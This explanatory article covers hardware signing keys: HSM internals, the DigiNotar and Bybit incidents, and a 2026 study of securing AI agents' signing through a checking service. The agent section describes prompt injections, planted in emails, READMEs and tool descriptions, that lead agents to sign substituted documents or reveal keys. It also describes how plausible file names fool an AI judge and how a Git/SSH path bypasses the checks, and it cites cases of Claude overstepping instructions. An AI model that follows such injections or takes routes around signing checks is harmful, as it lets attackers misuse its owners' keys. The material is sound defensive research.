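An HSM is a small computer with its own processor and memory, sold as a card that plugs into a server or as a box on the network. In *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!*, a talk at the 2019 Black Hat security conference, Bedrune and Campana listed HSM prices from $9,500 to $29,500 and noted that every publicly trusted certificate authority has to use one.

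Programs usually use an HSM through PKCS#11, a standard interface of about 70 functions. To create a signing key, a program calls the key-generation function. The HSM generates random numbers, computes a key pair from them in its own memory, and returns a handle for each key, which is a number that identifies the key in later calls. The program can read the public key, but if it tries to read the value of a well-configured private key, it gets an error.

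The error depends on each key's settings. A "sensitive" key may not leave the device unencrypted, and a separate setting, "extractable", controls whether it may leave encrypted. A program can make a key sensitive or switch off extraction, but the standard doesn't allow either change to be reversed.

Companies often leave a key extractable so that they can back it up. The HSM "wraps" the key by encrypting it under a second key, and another HSM can then load it. If the second key is carelessly given permission to decrypt ordinary data too, an attacker on the host can ask the HSM to wrap the signing key and then decrypt the result, which reveals the signing key unencrypted. The researcher Jolyon Clulow described weaknesses of this sort in 2003. Switching off extraction prevents this attack.

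### One signature, from the host to the device and back

Suppose a certificate authority wants to issue a certificate for a bakery's website.

1. The authority's software, on an ordinary server, writes out the certificate's contents: the site's name and public key, a serial number and two dates. It computes a 32-byte fingerprint of them.
2. The software opens a session with the HSM, logs in with a PIN and looks up the signing key by its label. The HSM returns the key's handle.
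3. The software sends the handle, the name of the signature method and the 32 bytes.
4. The HSM checks that the session has logged in and that the key's settings allow signing. It computes the signature in its own memory and returns it.
5. The software attaches the signature to the certificate.

The HSM receives a certificate's fingerprint, not the certificate. The fingerprint of a certificate for google.com is also 32 random-looking bytes, so it would pass the same checks as the bakery's. Whoever controls the host can therefore get an ordinary HSM to sign any certificate.

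An attacker may not even need to stay on the host. Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* points out that programs often keep their HSM credentials in files or environment variables. An attacker who copies them can use the key from any machine that can reach the HSM over the network, even though the key never leaves the hardware.

### Operator cards, quorums and certification

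The owner of an HSM can also require people to be present, by having the device activate a key only after one or more operators insert smart cards. A rule that requires any k of n cards is called a quorum. Adi Shamir published a common way to build one in 1979. The device picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and writes one point on the curve to each card. Any k points determine the curve and so reveal the secret, while k − 1 points are consistent with every possible secret.

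Certificate authorities use quorums most strictly for their root keys. They create each one in a ceremony where cardholders follow a written script in a locked room while an auditor watches. The HSM holding the key then usually stays offline until the next ceremony.

The US standard FIPS 140-2, cited in the 2023 code-signing rule, grades the hardware. Level 1 requires an approved algorithm but no specific physical protection. Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show tampering, and Level 3 requires the device to detect and respond to attempts to open it. Level 4 is for devices in places without physical protection, and the root keys of the internet's naming system are kept in Level 4 HSMs. The standard's successor, FIPS 140-3, keeps the four levels.

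Cards protect a key only when the device asks for them. According to Unmitigated Risk, operators originally had to use cards or tokens to unlock an HSM after a power failure, but owners can now set many models to unlock automatically. At other times, the HSM uses an active key to sign whatever a logged-in caller sends.

### DigiNotar: 531 false certificates

DigiNotar issued certificates for websites, Dutch government services and electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. It called in the security company Fox-IT in August 2011, and the Dutch interior ministry took over the investigation. Fox-IT published the final report, *Black Tulip*, in 2012.

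DigiNotar kept its HSMs and certificate servers in a highly secured room, on a part of its network with no direct connection to the internet. On 17 June 2011, an intruder got in through two public web servers running outdated software, then moved into the office network and reached the certificate servers on 1 July. The intruder controlled them from outside through remote-desktop sessions, relayed through a chain of compromised machines on a port normally used for web traffic. The certificate servers all belonged to one Windows domain, and the intruder had administrator rights over it.

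The intruder's attempts to sign certificates failed for more than a week. They began to work on Sunday 10 July, and by midnight the intruder had 85 false certificates from one server and 198 from another. Two more batches of 124 each followed on 18 and 20 July. The total was at least 531, because Fox-IT counted only certificates with conspicuous names, including Google, Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and Mossad. A script on one server contained lists of 113 signing requests and a boastful message from the intruder.

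### Why the keys were switched on

The keys in DigiNotar's HSMs worked only after someone had activated them with a smart card, so control of the servers alone was not enough to use them. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had activated the keys.

Fox-IT inferred that DigiNotar's signing keys must have been active because several of its servers automatically produced revocation lists, the signed lists of revoked certificates that a certificate authority regularly publishes. Keeping the keys active to sign these lists also left them available to the intruder.

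The intruder also compromised the server that managed certificates for card payments in shops, leaving password-cracking tools behind. But DigiNotar reported that the smart card for its key had stayed in a vault throughout, and the server had produced no automatic revocation lists. This was the only certificate authority that Fox-IT could clear. The vault claim rests on DigiNotar's word, but it fits the logs, which show no activity on that server during the break-in.

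### What the google.com certificate did

A false certificate is useful to someone who can also redirect a victim's traffic. In August 2011 an attacker sent people in Iran who were trying to reach Google to an impostor site, probably by planting false entries in the servers that translate site names into network addresses. The site presented a DigiNotar certificate for google.com, which browsers accepted as genuine, so the attacker could collect passwords, login cookies and email.

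Fox-IT measured the attack from requests to DigiNotar's certificate status service. Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid. Between 30 July and 29 August, the service returned "good" for this certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the rest came from proxies and similar relays. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people can share an address and some old browsers never made this check.

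The attack became public because Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a help forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

### Why DigiNotar could not recover

DigiNotar had noticed the break-in on 19 July, when staff repaired an automated test that checked issued certificates against the company's records. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. It missed the google.com certificate, whose serial number survived only in a database file deleted from the server.

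Revocation works by serial number, but the certificate software's logs recorded names without serial numbers. For 198 of the 531 certificates, Fox-IT found a log entry but no certificate. The logs and databases were also unreliable, because they were on servers that the intruder controlled and had altered.

The HSMs could have supplied an independent record. Their maker recommended sending their logs to a separate server, but DigiNotar hadn't done that, and the devices lost their logs whenever someone switched them off.

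The software may have been able to issue a certificate with the same serial number and dates as an existing one but a different public key. Nobody could then tell which of DigiNotar's certificates were genuine, even among those dated before the break-in. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. *Operation Black Tulip*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also faults the company for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities.

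Keeping the keys in hardware seems to have stopped the intruder from getting more signatures after losing access in July, which is its usual benefit. This helped little, because the google.com certificate was valid for two years. Without a trustworthy list of what the HSMs had signed, DigiNotar was hardly better off than if the intruder had copied the keys.

### Bybit: three approvals on one altered page

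Bybit kept much of its customers' Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a multi-signature wallet. This is a program on the blockchain that pays out money only when enough of the listed keys have signed. Bybit's wallet needed three signatures, and the transaction that emptied it carried valid signatures from three of six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). The signers used hardware wallets, pocket-sized devices that hold a private key and sign when the user presses a button. They prepared transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe.

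The Bybit attackers tampered with Safe's web page. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* combines dates from several investigations. On 4 February 2025 a developer at Safe ran a malicious program on a Mac. The next day the attackers used the developer's session tokens, which were valid for up to 12 hours, to enter Safe's Amazon cloud account. The tokens were bearer secrets, so the attackers got past the second login factor. Safe confirmed this in a statement reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). By 19 February the attackers had replaced part of the page's code with their own script. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) cites an interim report by the security company Sygnia, which traced the theft to this highly targeted script.

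Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, published the script and explained it. For everyone else the page worked normally. When one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from the targeted wallet, the script did the following:

1. It saved a copy of the transaction that the signer had asked for.
2. It swapped in the attackers' transaction and sent that to the signer's wallet to sign.
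3. Once the signer had approved, it put the original transaction back on the page and kept the new signature.

Bybit's wallet was a small program that held the funds and stored the address of a second program, which contained the rules for paying them out. The attackers' transaction used a delegatecall, which runs another program's code as though it were the wallet's own and lets that code change what the wallet stores. The code had a function named "transfer", like an ordinary payment, but the transaction moved no money and only replaced the stored address with the address of the attackers' program.

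From then on the attackers' program controlled the wallet. The attackers submitted the three signatures themselves on 21 February, which anyone could have done, and needed no further approval. They emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or under three minutes. The FBI (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korea.

Nobody forged a signature. Each device correctly signed the message it received, and the blockchain correctly accepted the three signatures.

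### Blind signing

Blind signing means approving a message on a device that shows it only as a fingerprint or in a form the signer can't interpret. The signer has to rely on another screen to know what the message does, and at Bybit that was Safe's page. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) gives the altered interface and blind signing as the two reasons the signers couldn't see what they were signing.

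A better screen would have given the signers only limited help. A standard called EIP-712 lets a device display a message's fields one by one, and Rivas and colleagues reproduced the attackers' transaction on a wallet that supports it. The display showed a destination address, a long string of digits and an operation code. The clearest sign of trouble was that the code was 1, for a delegatecall, instead of 0. EIP-712 doesn't decode an instruction nested inside another, so the device could not show that the string would replace the wallet's rules. Bybit had also made a similar, legitimate delegatecall in January, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have approved it.

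The signers don't seem to have read the fields closely. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* notes that Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, admitted not verifying the transaction data on the device.

The quorum added little protection beyond that of a single signer because all the signers relied on the same page. If three signers checked independently and each had a 10% chance of approving a bad transaction, all three would approve it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If all three read the same altered page and check nothing else, they will nearly always approve the transaction together.

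According to The Block, this had also happened in October 2024, when thieves took $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital. Its developers' compromised laptops displayed a normal transaction while their Ledger and Trezor devices signed another. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) adds the exchange WazirX, which lost $230 million that July, and notes that in each case the attackers compromised the computers used to manage the systems rather than exploiting a flaw in the blockchain code.

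### Which defences would have stopped them

A defence that would have worked against one of these attacks often fails against the other, because the attackers controlled different parts of the signing process. The DigiNotar intruder controlled the machines that called the HSM, and no person was involved in each signature. At Bybit, people approved the signatures, but the attackers controlled what they saw just before doing so.

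| Defence | DigiNotar | Bybit |
|---|---|---|
| Several people approve every signature | Would probably have stopped it | Was in place and failed |
| Rate limit on the device | Fewer certificates, but one was enough | No effect on a single signature |
| Log that the host can't alter | Would have identified the false certificates | Existed, but too late to help |
| Trusted display on the device | No effect, because nobody was looking | Might have stopped it, with readable text |
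| Device that checks the message | Depends on the rule | Would have stopped it, with a suitable rule |

If DigiNotar's HSMs had required cards for each signature, the intruder working on a Sunday could not have signed anything. But one of its servers held records of more than 46,000 certificates, and people approving requests at that volume soon approve them without reading. Certificate authorities therefore usually reserve the full card ceremony for root keys, which sign rarely.

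Rate limits work best against attacks that need many signatures. A limit of 20 certificates a day would have cut the DigiNotar intruder's 283 on 10 July to 20. But a limit of one a day would still have allowed a google.com certificate, because that was the first false certificate issued on each of the two servers. A spending limit might not have protected Bybit either, because the amount in the attackers' transaction was zero.

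A log kept away from the host would have given DigiNotar the list of issued certificates it lacked, and perhaps a way to survive. The operator of such a log can make it tamper-evident by linking each entry to the fingerprint of those before it, so that nobody can remove or change an entry without altering every later fingerprint. Website certificates now have public logs like this, and Chrome has required proof of logging for new certificates since 2018. Google could find a false google.com certificate there without waiting for a user in Iran to report a warning. Bybit's signatures went onto a public blockchain, which is also tamper-evident, but nobody could reverse the payments it recorded.

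### A device that checks before it signs

An HSM that can interpret the messages it is asked to sign could reject bad ones. Some companies already run their own code inside HSMs to enforce quorums, time-of-day restrictions and rate limits. They often build the message there too, so the host never supplies the bytes to sign. Unmitigated Risk gives Apple's account-recovery system and some cryptocurrency firms as examples.

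Bybit could have used a simple rule because the wallet normally sent money to the company's own day-to-day wallet. A device or wallet program that allowed only plain transfers would have rejected the delegatecall, whatever the web page displayed. Rivas and colleagues recommend a wallet program limited to the functions Bybit needed, and also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies.

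A certificate authority has a harder problem, because a certificate's format doesn't show whether Google asked for it. A signing device could hold certificates for well-known domains until a person approves them. It could also sign a message only after the authority has published a record of it. Möller (2025), in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey*, built a prototype that applies this second rule to signatures in general.

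The TKey is an open-source USB device that runs small programs, and each program gets its own secret:

program secret = hash(device secret, program code, optional user secret)

signing key = derived from HMAC(program secret, signature type + approved submitters + logging policy)

HMAC is a keyed fingerprint that nobody can compute without the program secret. Because the key depends on both the code and the policy, an attacker who loosens the rules gets a different key, whose signatures no verifier trusts. Before the device signs a message, an approved submitter must record it in Sigsum, a public log. Independent witnesses countersign the log's state so that its operator can't show different versions to different people. The device signs only after checking the resulting proof. The program that checks the signature, such as a computer's start-up firmware, needs no changes.

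An attacker who controls the host and has an approved submitter's key can still get a malicious message signed, but only after leaving a public record. Sigsum records fingerprints instead of full messages, so the key's owner has to watch for entries that don't match anything they submitted. DigiNotar's repaired test made much the same comparison, but on records that the intruder could edit. The prototype takes about 15 seconds to produce an ECDSA signature, which is fast enough for software releases but too slow for a busy certificate authority.

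Möller also wrote a program for the log's own key. It stores the last state it signed and signs a new one only when given proof that the new state extends the old. A compromised log server therefore can't get two conflicting histories signed. Someone with physical access could still defeat this protection if they could back up and restore the device's memory.

### Getting a key out of an HSM

Everything so far assumes that an attacker on the host can't copy the key. Bedrune and Campana, who work for Ledger, tested that assumption on an HSM card certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. Their attacker could run commands on the host but had no password for the HSM. They found several flaws in how the card handled requests that need no login, and used them to run their own code inside it. They then copied the card's encrypted storage and the key that decrypts it, and recovered the HSM's secrets on another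 computer.

They also found a flaw in how the card checked updates, which let them install firmware the vendor hadn't signed. They used this to plant a backdoor that survived later updates and controlled the card's random number generator. Any key the card made afterwards could have been predictable to them.

The researchers studied one model, which they did not name, and said that the study did not cover other vendors. The vendor released new firmware. The card had a respectable certificate even though its internal software dated from 2009 and ran every program as root. The researchers suggested that this was possible because certification mostly covers physical attacks rather than requests sent to the card by an attacker on the host.

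An HSM can also leak keys while following the standard. In 2015 Cem Paya, then at the cryptocurrency company Gemini, described a PKCS#11 function, switched on by default in SafeNet's HSMs, that makes a new key out of a slice of an existing one. If an attacker takes a slice of 8 bits, it has only 256 possible values. The attacker has the HSM compute something with the slice and tries all 256 until the answer matches. A 256-bit key has 32 such slices, so

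guesses needed ≤ 32 × 256 = 8,192,

compared with up to 2²⁵⁶ for the whole key at once.

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab recovered ECDSA keys from a YubiKey by measuring the electromagnetic signals its chip gave off while signing. The flaw was in code from the chipmaker Infineon that had been in use for 14 years and had passed about 80 certification evaluations. Yubico's small HSM had the same flaw. The attacker needs physical possession of the device, so root on the host isn't enough. But owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so only new YubiKeys got the fix.

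Owners of HSMs therefore need to know which firmware was running when an attacker controlled the host. If the vendor has since patched a flaw that exposed keys to the host, the owner should replace the key even if every signature in the device's log is accounted for, because the log doesn't record signatures made elsewhere with a copied key.

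## An AI agent given a hardware signing key: the keystore experiment of 2026

An AI agent with a hardware key has the weaknesses of both DigiNotar and Bybit, because it calls the hardware itself and decides what to sign partly from text that strangers may have written. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested this arrangement at Huawei's Hardware Systems Security Lab in Helsinki. Their agents could request signatures from a keystore, such as an HSM or a TPM, but could not read the keys.

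An attacker who can't copy the key has to get the agent to misuse it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing* (Sambrook, 2026), a poster for the same project, describes the main risk as the gap between what the user intended and what the agent tries to do.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story behind that term. Tymshare, which sold time on its computers, had a compiler that recorded statistics about its own use. To store them, the compiler had permission to write files in its own directory. Users could also tell the compiler where to write debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing file.

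Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to state which one it was using. An agent with a signing tool has the same problem. Its owner gives it authority to request signatures, but an email or a web page can influence what it asks to have signed.

Hardy proposed that the caller pass a capability instead of a file name. A capability is an object that both identifies one file and grants permission to write to it. Approving one exact document for signature is similar.

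*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of popular software for building AI agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All of them let a developer limit which tools an agent can call, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were allowed. In a demonstration with a mock shop, LangChain's standard code followed the model's output and changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's.

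### An approved patch and an unwritten fix

Sambrook and Sovio use two requests to a coding agent as their running example. In one, the operator has already reviewed a patch and asks the agent to apply it word for word and commit it, so the operator knows the content before the agent starts.

In the other, the operator asks the agent to find a bug, fix it and commit the result. The agent writes the fix only after reading the repository, which may contain instructions that an attacker planted in a README file, so the operator can't approve the content in advance.

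Both requests go through a service that the researchers placed between the agent and the keystore. The agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The service has five layers:

1. **Identity.** The operator registers the agent and the keystore beforehand, with a list of the tools the agent may use. An unregistered program can't open a session.
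2. **Session.** At each turn of the conversation, the agent and the service exchange keys, and the agent receives an encrypted token. The token holds a signing quota, an expiry time and the exact words of the user's request, fixed before the agent reads anything else. In the tests, a session lasted five minutes and allowed 15 signatures.
3. **Fixed rules.** The service checks the quota and the permitted tools. It compares the document with any that the operator has approved, and notes whether the agent has fetched outside content. No AI model takes part.
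4. **An AI judge.** A small language model compares the signing request with the user's original words and answers "approve", "block" or "unsure". The service then asks a person to decide if the judge is unsure, if outside content is involved, or if the operator approved nothing in advance.
5. **Hardware.** The keystore signs and returns only the signature.

The researchers attacked the session layer directly, without an AI model. They replayed an old key exchange, altered a token, tried to rewrite the user's request and tried to exceed the quota, but all 80 attempts failed.

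### Committing to the document before the agent reads anything

The approved patch gets the strongest protection, which depends on the order of events:

1. The operator's program computes c = SHA-256(approved document), a 32-byte fingerprint.
2. It registers c with the service, using a function that is not among the agent's tools.
3. The agent starts work and may read hostile text.
4. The agent asks for a signature on a document p. The service computes SHA-256(p) and refuses unless the result equals c.

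Hidden instructions can change p but not c. To get past the check, an attacker would need a different document with the same fingerprint, and finding one would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses with any publicly known method. An attacker who helped write the approved document could prepare a matching pair in advance, but that would take about 2¹²⁸ guesses.

The service keeps only one fingerprint per session, and each new one replaces the last. The researchers decided against keeping a list of fingerprints because an old entry would let the agent sign one approved document when the operator wanted another.

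The fingerprint doesn't protect an operator who approves a bad patch. It also seems to cover only the document, not the choice of key. The test prompts told agents to sign with any available key, so an operator with both a test key and a release key should restrict the session to one of them.

*ZeroGate* (2026), a system for controlling agents' actions on cloud services, fixes both the destination and the SHA-256 fingerprint of a file before an agent uploads it. Checking only the destination would let the agent upload a different file to an approved place.

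*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) deals with payments in a web browser. A malicious page can show a payment to Alice until the user clicks "approve", then substitute another recipient as the request goes out. The card's software records the approved recipient and amount and blocks the outgoing request if either differs. A similar swap deceived Bybit's approvers, but it happened just before the signature.

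Git commits don't fit the scheme well because Git signs the whole commit record, including the previous commit and the times, which the operator usually doesn't know in advance. The prototype therefore signs only the fingerprint of the project's files and the commit message. Git can't verify that signature, and a code-hosting site wouldn't accept it.

The signature also proves less because it leaves out the previous commit. It would fit the same files at any point in the project's history, so an attacker might use it to bring back an old version with a known flaw. Sambrook and Sovio leave producing proper Git signatures to whoever deploys the system. To fix this, the service could check the files and message against the fingerprint, then fill in the rest of the commit record itself.

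### Two baselines for two questions

The main experiment used three openly available models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent's task was to sign a contract, sometimes after reading emails. The attacks came in text the agent read, using a standard wrapper from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Each model faced 12 combinations of task and attack, four times with protection and four times without, for a total of 144 trials per mode across the three models.

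The meaning of "without protection" depended on the attack. When the attacker wanted the wrong document signed, the agent still used the keystore, but the researchers switched off the checks in front of it to measure whether hardware alone prevents misuse. When the attacker wanted the private key itself, the agent had a tool for reading ordinary files, one of which contained the key, so the baseline measured how often an agent gives up a key it can read.

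| Attacker's goal | Arrangement without protection | Successes without protection | Successes with all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | Keystore, checks off | 16 of 72 (22.2%) | 0 of 72 |
| Sign another document before the real task | Keystore, checks off | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Reveal the private key | Key in an ordinary file | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 0 of 36 |
| All attacks | Both | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

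Hardware prevented copying, because the protected agent had no key file to read, but hardware alone didn't prevent misuse, since 18 of the 108 attempts to get a wrong document signed succeeded. The combined fall from 18.1% to 0% mixes these two results, so the separate rows are more informative.

The paper gives an upper bound of 2.6% for the protected rate, from a standard 95% confidence interval. With no successes in n trials and z = 1.96, that is

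upper bound = z² ÷ (n + z²) = 3.84 ÷ 147.84 ≈ 2.6%.

The bound on the success rate is too cautious for the attacks in the experiment. A fingerprint comparison rejects the wrong document every time, so these attacks should never succeed unless the code has a bug. The bound doesn't apply to attacks in general, because the 144 trials repeated 12 scenarios and did not sample the methods a determined attacker might invent.

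Without protection, results varied widely between models. Qwen signed a substituted document in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key, while DeepSeek signed a substituted document in 1 of 24 trials and revealed the key in 6 of 12. The system prompt told all the models to follow every instruction without refusing, so these results are a poor estimate of how often a commercial agent would fall for the same attack.

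The researchers excluded a fourth model, Minimax-M27, which followed the attacker only once in 48 trials. They argued that they couldn't credit the layers with stopping attacks that the model itself refused. Including it would lower the baseline to 27 of 192, or 14.1%. The exclusion makes the problem look somewhat larger but doesn't affect the finding that the fingerprint check works.

The layers also did not block legitimate work. With protection on, the models completed all ten harmless tasks they attempted. The gpt-oss model declined two tasks whether or not protection was on.

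In a separate test, the researchers hid instructions in the tool descriptions that agents read. Without the checks, the hidden instructions redirected the signature in 9 of 9 trials with gpt-oss, 8 of 9 with DeepSeek and none with Qwen. With a registered fingerprint, no attack succeeded. The service compares only the final document with the fingerprint, so it doesn't matter how the attacker reached the agent.

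Although the paper's running example is a Git commit, the attacks it measured tried to obtain signatures on files. Calls to the commit tool go through the same checks, but the paper reports no separate success rate for it.

### An AI judge that sees a file name

If no fingerprint is registered, the fourth layer, the judge, is the first that could detect a substituted document. The judge receives the user's request and a few facts about the signing call, such as the file's name, its size and part of its fingerprint. It doesn't receive the document or the agent's explanation, because an attacker could plant text in either to influence it. Its main clue is therefore the name of a file that the agent chose.

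To measure the judge alone, the researchers switched off the fingerprint check and the rule about asking a person. In most of these tests, the user asked for a signature on `contract.txt` and the attacker tried to substitute another file. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

| User's request | Substituted file | Model | Attack success, judge off | Attack success, judge on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign `contract.txt` | `appendix_b.txt` | gpt-oss | 90.0% | 0% |
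| Sign `contract.txt` | `appendix_b.txt` | DeepSeek | 90.0% | 0% |
| Sign `contract.txt` | `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` | gpt-oss | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Sign `contract.txt` | `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` | DeepSeek | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Open-ended, naming no file | `appendix_b.txt` | gpt-oss | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The judge caught every substitute with an unrelated name but blocked none of the 60 trials in which the name was plausible. The small differences in the last three rows are due to chance. An attacker who can plant a file can usually choose its name too, so the judge won't stop anyone who knows how it works.

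The judge had looked better in an earlier test, where attack success fell from 78.3% to 0%. But the substitute in that test was called `budget_leak.txt`, and the judge's instructions told it to block names containing words such as "leak". Sambrook and Sovio deserve credit for running the harder test and reporting it as a central finding.

Anthropic made a similar choice in Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the tools' results so that they can't mislead the classifier.

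Even so, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also had more information than the keystore's judge, because it sees the whole command and not just a file name.

Sambrook and Sovio keep their judge for convenience. It blocks crude attacks before a person has to answer a question about them, and it adds about one second to each request. They say an operator could remove the judge without weakening any of the system's guarantees.

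### When the answer has to come from a person

For a fix that has not been written yet, the guarantee depends on a rule that sends every signing request without a registered fingerprint to a person, whatever the judge decides. The researchers tested the rule with an agent told to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing. Without the rule, attacks succeeded in 86.7% of trials with gpt-oss and 100% with DeepSeek; with it, none succeeded. The judge had approved all 264 signing calls, so the rule alone stopped the attacks.

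No person took part in these tests. The attack requests went unanswered until they expired, and the service treats expiry as refusal. In the harmless runs, the test program approved the requests automatically. The experiment shows that the service reliably requests approval, but not whether people would approve the harmless requests and refuse the attacks.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared with 93% in its earlier figures. This is discouraging, but it doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless.

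Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The comparison has two weaknesses, but the gap is too large for either to explain it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose release key is at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default.

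People without a software background also supervise agents poorly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through about 40% of these.

A second group in Yan's study set rules in advance and let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when asked they usually said yes. Deciding in advance protects the operator only if the decision is final, as it is with a registered fingerprint.

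What approvers see affects how many unsafe requests they approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge agents' requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when an ordinary prompt described the next action, but 24.2% when the screen showed the user's original instruction and the combined effect of the agent's steps. The fuller screen roughly doubled the median decision time, to 33 seconds, and reduced approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%.

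The study had only 20 people per screen and no preregistered analysis. The advantage over a plain chronological log of the same facts, which led to 32.5% unsafe approvals, could be due to chance.

Combining these rates with the keystore results gives a rough idea of what a real approver would do. If attackers get a malicious request as far as the person in 86.7% of attempts, then

attack success with an ordinary prompt ≈ 0.867 × 0.55 ≈ 48%,

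attack success with the better screen ≈ 0.867 × 0.242 ≈ 21%.

The numbers come from different tasks and people, so neither product is a forecast. But both are far above the 0% the experiment recorded when nobody answered.

Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Watching the agent and stopping it when it goes wrong partly compensates for the automatic approvals. This doesn't suit signing, which takes a fraction of a second and can't be undone by stopping the agent afterwards.

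A better approach is for the operator to approve the fix after it is written. The agent writes it without access to the key, the operator reviews the complete change, and the operator's program registers the change's fingerprint. A new session then signs exactly that change. The operator answers one question about finished work instead of many about single steps. In Anthropic's figures, users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people look harder at such questions.

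The prototype doesn't limit how many questions reach the person, so an attacker could wear the approver down before sending the request that matters. Sambrook and Sovio plan to cap the number of questions per session.

### An emulator, a TPM and a queue

Most of the experiment used SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates an HSM through PKCS#11, instead of real hardware. It provides no tamper resistance, and an attacker with root could copy its keys from memory. The researchers also connected the service to a real Infineon TPM by changing one setting. The TPM passed their integration tests, but they did not repeat the attacks on it. They expect the same results, which is reasonable because the service compares fingerprints before the request reaches the device.

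Excluding the agent's own thinking time, a signature took about 10 milliseconds with the emulator and about 350 with the TPM. The judge added roughly another second in both cases.

The TPM and the judge both slowed down when several agents signed at once. With 20 agents sharing the TPM, 67 of 100 signing requests failed, almost all because their five-minute sessions expired while they were still queued. The judge could handle fewer than one request a second, however many agents were waiting. The design therefore suits commits, contracts and software releases, but not a service that signs thousands of login tokens.

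The prototype also keeps its audit record in an ordinary log that anyone controlling the machine could edit. After an attack, the operator would struggle, as DigiNotar did, to work out what the device had signed.

### A way around every check, through Git and SSH

Developers can already use a hardware key without any of this. Git can sign commits with an SSH key, and one line in the OpenSSH settings points OpenSSH to a PKCS#11 device. After that, running `git commit` makes OpenSSH get the signature directly from the device.

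The key stays in the hardware, but the request bypasses the service that checks sessions, fingerprints and approvals. If an agent can run shell commands on a machine set up this way, a hidden instruction can make it commit a backdoor with a valid signature. Sambrook and Sovio therefore warn that the two paths must never share a key. Developers should have one key for their own tools and another for the agent's service, with different PINs if both are on the same device. The OpenSSH setting should not be on any machine the agent can reach.

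An ordinary SSH agent, the program that Docker's sandboxes use to sign commits, poses a similar risk. According to the manual reproduced in Arch Linux's *ssh-agent*, the SSH agent's socket is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". This includes an AI agent that runs under its owner's account.

Separate keys don't protect against an attacker with root on the machine that runs the checking service. Sambrook and Sovio exclude a compromised operating-system kernel from their threat model. Their service is an ordinary Python program that has to log in to the keystore with a PIN, so an attacker with root could read the PIN from the program's memory and send requests straight to the device. The attacker could also change the registered fingerprint.

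Running the service on a separate signing server would put the PIN and the fingerprint out of that attacker's reach. The program that registers fingerprints also has to be off the agent's machine, or the attacker could use it to approve their own document.

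## Keys released only to attested code: AWS Nitro Enclaves and the TEE.fail attack

A separate signing server would protect the Huawei prototype's checks from an attacker with root, but a company has to buy and run one. An enclave provides similar separation on a machine the company already rents. It also lets a remote key service check which program is requesting a key before releasing it.

### A second virtual machine with one connection

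Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, which it calls instances. A customer can split off some of an instance's processors and memory to make an enclave, a second virtual machine with its own kernel. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* calls the original machine the parent instance.

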